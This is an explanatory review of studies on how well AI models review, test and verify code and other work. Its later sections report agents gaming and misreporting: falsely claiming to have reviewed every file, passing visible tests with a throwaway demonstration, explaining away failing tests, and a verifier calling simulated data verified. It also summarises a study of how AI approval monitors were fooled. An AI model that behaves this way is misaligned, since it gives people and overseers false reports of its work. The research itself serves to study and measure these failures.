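A model related to a judge can share the judge's preferences even if it has a different name. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the students against each other. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under the judge it was trained on exceeds its average win rate under the two judges being compared. For example, if each student wins 60% of the time under its own judge and 40% under the other, its average is 50% and the score is 20%.

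The score was 23.6% for students of GPT-4o and Gemini built on the small model Mistral 7B, but about zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect depends heavily on the pair of teacher models. With GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Who wrote the student's training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
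| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A different model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from another series by the same developer | 2.8% |

The judges' accuracy at recognising their students' answers was close to random guessing or worse, but in 82% of cases a simple text classifier identified which of three students had written an answer. The students had evidently picked up recognisable habits, and the judges favoured some of them without identifying their source. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, from 17.5% to 9%. Hiding the author's name from a sibling reviewer would therefore leave much of the preference in place.

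A judge can prefer a student model's answer without missing an error in it, but Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it wrongly favoured a model trained on its outputs more often than it wrongly rejected one. The two error rates differed by 17.8 percentage points. A prompt meant to counter the bias left the gap at 18.3 points, while adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

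The leakage was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on programming and writing. A reviewer that looks for one specific defect may be less exposed than a judge that picks the better of two answers, because style affects the reviewer's verdict less.

### An experiment that would separate the reasons

To separate missing knowledge, anchoring and leniency, researchers need errors that an agent made in ordinary work. Tests or later bug reports, not a reviewer's opinion, should determine what counts as an error. The sample must include errors that the agent would notice if asked to look again. The natural errors in Tsui's study were ones the models had already left uncorrected, so the models' accuracy in the original position was zero from the start.

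The same model would then review each error under four conditions.

| | Presented as the reviewer's own earlier turns | Presented in a user's message as another agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Full working conversation | Context and ownership | Context only |
| Request and finished work only | Ownership only | Neither |

Anchoring should raise the miss rate in the top row relative to the bottom row, and leniency should raise it in the left column relative to the right. Comparing an ordinary same-session review with one in a fresh session changes both the row and the column, so it can show that a fresh session helps but not why.

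A high miss rate in all four conditions would suggest that the reviewer lacks the relevant knowledge, although it may instead have failed to look in the right place. Asking it directly about the faulty behaviour would help distinguish the two. If it answers correctly, it had the knowledge and needed a better checklist. Each condition should also include correct work, because a reviewer that objects to everything would otherwise look excellent.

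Because every error appears in all four conditions, the sample need not be very large. If removing the conversation lowered the miss rate from 40% to 30%, and the verdicts with and without it differed on a fifth of the errors, about 155 errors would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Repeating the reviews with another model's errors would show whether the leniency depends on the reviewer actually having written the work, as Khullar and colleagues' ratings suggest.

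## What a fresh session, a different model or more effort adds to review

A team that wants a second opinion on a model's work can ask the same model in a fresh session, ask a different model, or have the reviewer think for longer. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on code. The results are hard to compare because a different model is usually also better or worse at reviewing.

### The same model in a fresh session

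To test his fresh-session proposal, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. The same model then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. For example, one error made a function that counts working days include Saturdays. Claude reviewed each piece either in the session that had produced it or in a fresh session that contained only the finished piece.

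Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines recall (the share of planted errors that a review found) with precision (the share of its findings that matched a planted error):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reviewer that flags everything has high recall but low precision, so its F1 is low. Fresh-session reviews reported an average of 4.5 problems, of which 1.4 matched one of the five planted errors, giving a precision of 31%, a recall of 28% and an F1 of about 29%.

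Fresh-session review had an average F1 of 28.6% over all usable runs, compared with 27.1% for same-session review, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.26). Song first reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, but based this on only the first of three runs. Fresh-session review scored 37.2% in that run, and 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two.

Song later excluded one same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so nobody could confirm that a model had produced them. Including that run would have made the fresh session's advantage statistically significant. No raw output survives for any of Claude's other reviews, and Song describes their records as unverified.

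The experiment may also have understated what a fresh session can do. Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation contained none of the reasoning behind them and little to anchor the reviewer. The fresh sessions also often reviewed in English, while the automatic scoring looked for keywords from a Korean answer key.

A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a fresh session. Part of this gap may come from the second review's prompt, which told the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. Song scored that review separately from the first, so a model that followed the prompt would get no credit for errors it had already reported.

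### Two reviews by one model or by two

Counting the errors that two reviews find between them is fairer. Song (2026) did this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* after adding 540 reviews of the same work, done by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 900 sessions. Reviewing alone, GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, about 32%, and Flash scored between 24% and 27%. None of the outside models differed significantly from Claude in a fresh session, but the pairs differed more than the single reviewers did.

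| Two reviews | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Claude, twice in the original session | 53 of 150 (35.3%) |
| Claude, in two fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude in the original session and GPT-5.4 | 77 of 150 (51.3%) |
| Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair's 14-point lead over two fresh Claude sessions is statistically significant, but much of it may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in its one review, as many as the two Claude reviews found together. Testing whether mixing models helps therefore requires comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces for which every review succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. This four-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2 to +10 points).

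The two models' misses overlapped about as much as in the running example. Claude missed 94 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86 and both missed 65, which gives an error correlation of 0.31. GPT-5.4 found 63% of the errors that Claude had found but only 31% of those that Claude had missed. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found by at least one model from 56.7% to 58.0%.

Claude in a fresh session had a higher F1 than any outside model on code, but every outside model did better than Claude on the tutorials. Song did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, and there were only ten pieces of each kind. By a rough keyword count, 136 of the outside models' nearly 2,000 false alarms were claims that a feature or tool specific to Claude didn't exist, a mistake Claude would be less likely to make.

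Song also checked the main result against public data from early 2024, in which models looked for errors that GPT-4 and Llama 2 had made in ordinary answers. In that data, replacing one of two same-model reviews with one by a different model raised the share of errors found by only 0.5 points (interval −1.2 to 2.2). Whenever the mixed pair caught more errors, it also rejected more correct answers, so it may simply have been stricter. The models are old and the task was different, but the result still gives reason to doubt that the 14 points would carry over to natural errors.

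### When the reviewer rewrites the code

A reviewer that changes the work can also damage it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (July 2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 medium and hard competition problems and then review both sets. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and had to return a complete program. Hidden tests determined which programs were correct.

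| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two-thirds of its own failing drafts, so a model can usefully review its own work even when it can't run the code. Some of the repairs were trivial, though. In at least one case, Claude only removed code-block markers that had stopped the test program from reading an otherwise correct solution. Xiang and colleagues inspected only a few cases by hand, so the number of such fixes is unknown.

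Claude's success in reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts may reflect its much greater programming ability rather than a benefit of cross-model review. Claude scored 91.4% working alone, so it would have scored about as well as a reviewer if it had ignored the drafts and solved the problems itself. Having Claude write the programs was more accurate than having it review GPT-5.5's drafts and cost about half as much ($0.23 per problem against $0.44). Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate the effect of which model reviews which from the effect of the gap in ability.

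Each model reviewed both sets of drafts, so adding up the results gives a rough comparison. After review, 204 of 232 programs were correct when the same model wrote and reviewed them, compared with 200 when the writer and reviewer were different models. Each total includes Claude and GPT-5.5 once as reviewer, so neither total benefits from having the better reviewer. With Claude as the reviewer, 210 programs were correct, compared with 194 for GPT-5.5. The experiment therefore provides a fair amount of evidence that using a better model as reviewer helps, but no sign that using a different one does. This comparison assumes that a good reviewer adds the same amount whoever wrote the draft, which is doubtful here because Claude's drafts left so little to fix.

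Whether a review like this is worth having also depends on how often the drafts are wrong. If a share f of drafts fail, the review raises the number of correct programs only when

f × (share of failing drafts fixed) > (1 − f) × (share of working drafts broken)

On these figures, Claude's review of GPT-5.5 helps as long as more than about 7% of the drafts fail. GPT-5.5's review of Claude would help only if more than about 29% failed, and only 9% did. (The second threshold is very uncertain, since it depends on three fixes out of ten.)

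In the cases that Xiang and colleagues inspected, helpful reviews tended to repair one detail, while harmful ones replaced a working method. GPT-5.5, for instance, replaced a correct solution based on a sorted list with a different one that failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether to intervene before it writes any code. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) similarly recommends letting the agent that acts on review comments leave the hard ones to people.

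### More effort from the same reviewer

Many current models have an effort setting that determines how much they think and how many commands they run before answering. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which three sibling models from Anthropic reviewed the same 90 patches for Django, a web framework written in Python. AI agents had written the patches, and all had passed the ordinary tests. Under stricter tests and a later check of the labels, 55 counted as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests, but had no internet access.

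| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort | Cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | $0.008 |

More effort helped every model, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Opus improved mostly between low and medium effort. At low effort it did no thinking in 18 of its 90 reviews, and it approved the patch in all 18. False alarms were much rarer. Opus rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at every setting, and Haiku rejected between 2 and 7. Shen and colleagues registered their plan for Opus in advance, but not the plan for the two smaller models.

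If one patch in six (16.7%) is wrong, roughly the rate among Django patches that pass the ordinary tests, then 8.8% of the patches Opus accepts at high effort are wrong.

The 45% probably exaggerates how often the reviewers were at fault, because a stricter test can check for behaviour that the original bug report didn't require. Another copy of Opus judged that the report required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, and did not require it for 32. At high effort, Opus accepted one of the 6 and 17 of the 32. Without those 32 patches, the benefit of high effort was no longer statistically significant for any model. Nobody has checked these judgements by hand, and they come from a model that was itself under test. Shen and colleagues also changed 11 of the 90 labels after seeing the reviewers' verdicts, although their main conclusions were the same with the original labels.

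In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect and approved the patch anyway. Those reviews did not need a second model to notice the defect. If the defects mattered, clearer rules about what justifies a rejection might have been enough to prevent the approvals.

Knowing the official fix did not make Opus a better reviewer. Django's code is public, and Opus could often reproduce the official fix from the bug report alone. At high effort, it accepted 57% of wrong patches for bugs whose whole fix it had recalled, compared with 31% for bugs whose fix it had recalled only in part. Opus may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered. If the agents that wrote the patches had learned from the same fix, writer and reviewer would have a common cause of error. But the groups had only 28 and 26 patches, and the bugs with well-known fixes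 may have been harder to review.

Shen and colleagues also repeated 20 of Opus's high-effort reviews, and no verdict changed, so asking the same model again would have caught nothing new. With only 20 repeats, though, the true rate of change could be as high as 16%. Song's fresh Claude sessions varied more, sharing only about half of their findings, probably because an open-ended list leaves more room for variation than a verdict of accept or reject.

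Haiku at high effort rejected 5 of the 26 wrong patches that Opus had accepted at medium effort, although the two models' errors were highly correlated, at about 0.57. Raising Opus from medium to high effort caught only one of them and cost over three times as much as adding Haiku. However, adding Haiku would have raised false alarms from 2 to as many as 6, and the difference between five catches and one could easily be luck.

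### Natural bugs and a fair comparison

Two studies avoid the problem of planted errors by using real pull requests. In *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, Caridad (2026) collected 500 changes written by Claude Code and 500 written by OpenAI's Codex, then had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review all 1,000. Caridad works for Greptile, which sells AI code review and now offers a feature that sends each change to a model that did not write it.

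| Author of the change | Serious bugs found by Claude | Serious bugs found by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Codex | 53.7% | 50.5% |

In Caridad's comparison of two models, the one that had not written the code found slightly more of the bugs in each set of changes. Averaged over both sets, models found 55.3% of bugs when reviewing their own code and 57.9% when reviewing the other's. As in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, both averages include both models, so neither kind of review benefits from having the better reviewer. Caridad concluded that both models find more bugs in the other's code than in their own, but this is true only of GPT-5.5. Claude found 60.0% of the bugs in its own code and 53.7% of those in Codex's.

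A gap of 2.6 points is small, and Caridad gives no margin of error. If the two reviewers disagreed on a fifth of the bugs, a study would need about 2,300 bugs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. Caridad's answer key had about 1,500, including the less serious ones. The result is consistent with a small effect from leniency or shared blind spots when a model reviews its own work, but not with a large one.

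*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from a second model. Over two months, one software team had two to four models review each of 18 pieces of work, and a person then reconciled the findings into a list of 154 confirmed issues. Of these issues, 56.5% were found by only one model. On average, models from one AI developer found 33.6% of the issues, and models from two developers together found 57.1%.

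The 33.6% figure is misleadingly low because it counts a developer's models as missing issues in work they never reviewed. On work they did review, models found about 51% of the issues on average. OpenAI's models, which reviewed everything, found 59% on their own, more than the average for two developers. No model reviewed the same work twice, so a second run of the first model might also have found many more issues. Stone found cases that go against the idea that models can't find their own mistakes. When Opus reviewed code that Opus had written in another session, it found six issues that no other model caught.

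A decisive experiment would, like the one on self-review, start with natural errors revealed by tests or later failures, but these would come from at least two writing models. Stone's list came almost entirely from the reviewers' own findings, so it leaves out anything they all missed. Each model would review both writers' work, as in the experiments by Caridad and by Xiang and colleagues. Ideally, the two reviewers would catch about the same share of a third model's errors, so that a difference in ability isn't mistaken for a benefit of diversity.

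The comparison must also be at equal cost. Song matched the number of reviews but not their price, and one high-effort review by Opus 5.5 costs as much as 15 by Haiku. For the same money, a team could buy two fresh-session reviews by one model, two by the other, one by each, or a single longer review, and the experiment should include all four options.

Finally, the sample needs correct work as well as errors to measure false alarms, because instructions alone can change how many bugs a reviewer reports. In Caridad's early tests, GPT-5.5 made one or two comments per review and found few of the bugs, while Claude made seven or eight. While reasoning, GPT-5.5 often noticed a bug that it then left out of the review. Telling it to aim for seven to ten comments recovered much of what it had missed, but Caridad did not report how many false alarms this added. Researchers could adjust the options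 until they all produce the same number of false alarms, then compare the errors each one misses. They would need about 625 errors to detect a difference of five percentage points in miss rate between two options that disagree on a fifth of the errors.

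## Checks that rest on execution, proof or other outside evidence

Most of the reviewers compared so far, whether people or models, judge the work mainly by reading it. A test run, a proof checker or a measurement of the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a reader's leniency or inattention can't affect it. But someone still has to choose what to test, prove or measure, and that choice can repeat the worker's mistake.

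### Running tests

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. This avoids errors a reviewer might make in tracing the code, but the inputs can still be poorly chosen or the expected outputs wrong.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used stronger tests to recheck 11,041 patches from 30 leading coding agents. The patches had all passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the code had to give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so it passed 25 patches that would fail if the password were a number.

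Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write the new tests in stages. Simply asking for more tests exposed wrong patches in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for every line of code that the fix affects raised this only to 198. A test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault if it checks no output that depends on that line. When the model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed every test so far, along with tests to catch them, the total rose to 251.

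Stronger tests may also require more than the task did. Yu and colleagues used the official fixes as a guide, and found that the new tests for 53 tasks required details of those fixes. They corrected these tests, but some problems remained. Shen and colleagues used the corrected tests to label patches for their AI reviewers, then rechecked 60 patches labelled wrong and found that 8 were right. Seven had failed over a detail that the bug report did not specify, such as the name of a helper function, and one had failed because the test was broken. If the same proportion held for all the rejected patches, about 17% of the patches that passed the standard tests would be wrong, instead of 20%. Also excluding the 32 in the sample whose bug reports may not have required the tested behaviour would lower this to about 7%.

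### When an agent writes its own tests

A coding agent usually writes tests as well as code, so one misreading of the task can end up in both. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in a total of 263 stages, and checked each stage with tests the agents never saw. Agents finished 74% of stages with their own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. It follows that the agents' own tests passed at the end of about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests and 70% of those that failed them.

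Running the tests helps because the agent fixes the errors they expose. But it stops when the tests pass, so the errors that remain are mostly ones its tests cannot find. A user who hears that all the tests passed has therefore learned little about whether the work is right.

These hidden tests seem to have been fair, unlike some of the stronger tests for SWE-bench. Wang, Wu and colleagues examined 60 of the 239 stages that failed even though the agent's own tests covered every requirement and passed. The first expectation the code failed to meet was in the written requirements in 34 cases, followed from them in 12, and followed from the existing code in 14. Just over half of the 239 stages failed because of wrong logic or a misread requirement.

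*TDD-Agent* (2026) reports the same pattern. Most failed attempts passed the agent's own tests but not the project's, because the code and tests had converged on the same incomplete version of the task. Even poor tests can help. In *REAgent* (2026), only 23% to 46% of model-written tests were correct when judged against the official fix, but using them led to better repairs.

Agents also explain away failures. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with a failing test, and the agent blamed an older or unrelated problem in 321 of them. Only 23 of those explanations came after the agent had run the same test on the original code to see whether the failure was already there. Some of the explanations were probably right, since 45% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests.

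If an agent is given someone else's tests, its own misreading of the task no longer affects the expected outputs, but it can pass the tests without building what was requested. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could see the tests passed them with a throwaway demonstration, while the library they had been asked to build was unused or missing. Agents that could not see the tests built too little of the library.

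### Comparing with a separate reference

A reference is a second program trusted to be right, such as an older version, an official fix or a separate implementation. It supplies the expected output for any input, so a tester can try thousands of inputs without working out each answer. This removes the gaps left when one author picks all the cases. Shen and colleagues found three patches that had passed even the stronger tests but went wrong on an input that the official fix handled.

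The reference may contain its own mistakes, including any that come from a specification it shares with the new program. A comparison can also flag harmless differences, as it did in the 53 tasks whose tests treated one fix's details as requirements. Comparison works best when a team is rewriting an existing program. A new feature usually has no reference, and having a second coding agent write one brings back the problem of agents making overlapping errors.

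### Checking a formal proof

A proof checker covers every possible case at once. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

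The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No referee could have read it all. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed by computer both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

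A false step that fools an author may well fool a referee with the same training, but the proof checker Lean rejects it whoever wrote it. Separate checks also protect against a fault in one copy of the checking software or in one computer. They can't reveal that the wrong theorem was proved, because every checker would accept a valid proof of it.

For example, the zeta function is first defined as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which has a finite value only when the real part of s is above 1, and is never zero there. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of an extended version of this function. Someone who forgot the extension might state that every zero of the sum has real part one half. That statement is true and easy to prove, because the sum has no zeros, but it has no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis.

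Someone therefore has to read the theorem and the definitions behind it, which is far less work than reading the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, contained a short statement of the hypothesis before anyone had a proof, so checkers can compare a theorem with wording that its prover did not choose. Lean can also list the assumptions a proof uses, so checkers can see whether someone added an extra one.

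Most software has no ready-made formal specification. If a coding agent writes both the specification and the program, it can misunderstand what the user wants, build that mistake into both, and still prove that the program meets the specification.

### Measuring the real outcome

None of these checks finds a fault in the request itself. A program may do everything the customer asked for and still lose orders, and the surest way to find out is to count the orders. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) argues for tests like this, which compare results with the state of the real world, because an agent could trivially pass tests it wrote for itself. The argument doesn't show how many more errors such tests catch.

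Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how much it helps coding agents to be told only that their work failed. Ten agents worked through 280 chains of 20 requests, each request building on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests stood in for a person who runs the program and sees that something is wrong. Without feedback, the agents completed 51% of the chains on average. This rose to 59% when, after each failed request, they were told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the work.

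Starting afresh without the failure message did not help, so the gain came from being told about the failure. More specific messages helped more. In a test with two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by only two points at most. But the repairs sometimes broke features that had been working, and the share of chains in which this happened rose by 3 to 9 points.

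Real outcomes often arrive too late to prevent harm. In the same experiment, requests failed about twice as often when they built on an unnoticed mistake. A nurse cannot take back an injection the way a shop can reverse a bad change to its website. Outcome measurements therefore suit changes that a team can try on a small scale first, and errors common enough to show up quickly.

### Evidence that nobody reads

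In a long run, an agent may already have the evidence it needs and ignore it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 68 (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on anyway. For example, one verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

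They argue that a verifier adds little if it has only the information the worker used. One of the studies they cite is Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), in which AI monitors decided whether to approve payments. Every reliable way of fooling them worked through a source of evidence the monitors shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes had to block 7.4% to be equally safe.

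Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that a judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the failed runs, while tests could have caught it in 21%. These figures are tentative because Claude labelled the runs, no person has checked a sample of its labels, and nobody reran the tasks with a judge in place. Many of the tasks also involved answering questions using the web, and such answers are harder to test than code.

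They also cite a finding from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve models as coding agents on five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. Logs of the agents' actions showed that they skipped at least one file they were asked to review in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as reading the file. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

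Agents reported a planted defect 83% of the time if they had seen all the lines that revealed it, and 2% if they had not. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so agents probably skip files less often in ordinary work. A second model that reads only the final report cannot detect a skipped file, but a short program can do so by comparing the log with the list of files.

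### What a model judge can check

Many requirements have no test, so a model has to judge whether they are met. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge finished implementations, half right and half wrong, and the models were correct only 53% of the time. Seven of the ten accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

A system can use fixed checks wherever possible and a model for the rest, but someone has to decide which requirements a fixed check can settle. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A few lines of code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement.

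Rhodes asked four models to sort 832 such conditions into those a fixed check could settle and those that needed judgement. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. On the rules of a working AI agent, however, each model wrongly assigned between 29% and 71% of the conditions that needed judgement to a fixed check. On regulatory texts, including the EU's AI Act, the models erred in both directions. GPT-4o, which had relied too much on fixed checks most often for the agent's rules, hardly ever did so for regulations, and instead sent 74% of the checkable conditions to a judge.

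Understating how fully a program can check a rule wastes a model call, but overstating it can let violations through unnoticed. A program that searches a disclosure for the word "conflict" will approve it even if the conflict described is not the material one. Agents' rules may lead to this mistake because they refer to data fields whose names, such as "customer consent logged", sound like simple facts. If the agent fills in that field itself, the check relies on the agent's own claim. Rhodes therefore accepts a check only if it reads fields the agent cannot write and changing those fields changes the verdict.

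Rhodes first tried accepting checks that agreed with a reference model. Higher agreement did not mean that more of the conditions were checkable, because the reference model missed the same problems as the other models.

The exact percentages may not be reliable, because the agent's rules contained only 24 conditions that needed judgement, a model supplied most of the correct labels, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are old. But newer models may not be better at this, since a reasoning model that Rhodes added later overstated on 92% of those conditions.

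### A misread requirement and four checks

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to accept returns up to 30 days after delivery, but the agent counts from the order date. If an order takes three days to arrive, the program wrongly refuses returns on days 31 to 33 after the order. The program then goes through four checks.

| Check | What it compares | Can it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review in the same session | The code with the agent's understanding | Only if the agent rereads the request and notices |
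| The agent's own tests | The output with what the agent expects | Very unlikely |
| Another model's review | The code with the request, if the reviewer has it | Yes, if it notices the difference |
| A test written from the original request | The output with what the shop asked for | Yes, if it tries one of the three days |

When an agent reviews its own code, the code looks right because it does what the agent intended. Its tests might check that the code accepts a return on day 10 and refuses one on day 40, and both results are correct under either reading. A more careful agent would also test day 31, but it would expect a refusal and so write its mistake into the test.

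The other model's review is the first good chance to catch the error. A reviewer with the request can see that the request mentions delivery while the code uses the order date, but it might miss the difference, especially if a summary describes "a 30-day return window". Without the request, the reviewer would find that the code and tests agree.

The test written from the request can expose the fault without anyone spotting it in the code, because the test's author works from the shop's words without seeing how the agent interpreted them. Whether it does depends on which days are tested. Testing a return on one random day in the first 60 would expose the error 5% of the time, and testing 20 random days would expose it about 64% of the time. Testing a return exactly 30 days after delivery, the last day the shop allows, exposes it every time.

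That test also misses the error if its author misreads the rule the same way, which is more likely if the author is a similar model. If the shop had written only "within 30 days", the code could pass all four checks under either reading. Somebody would then have to ask the shop what it meant, or wait for customers to complain about refused returns.
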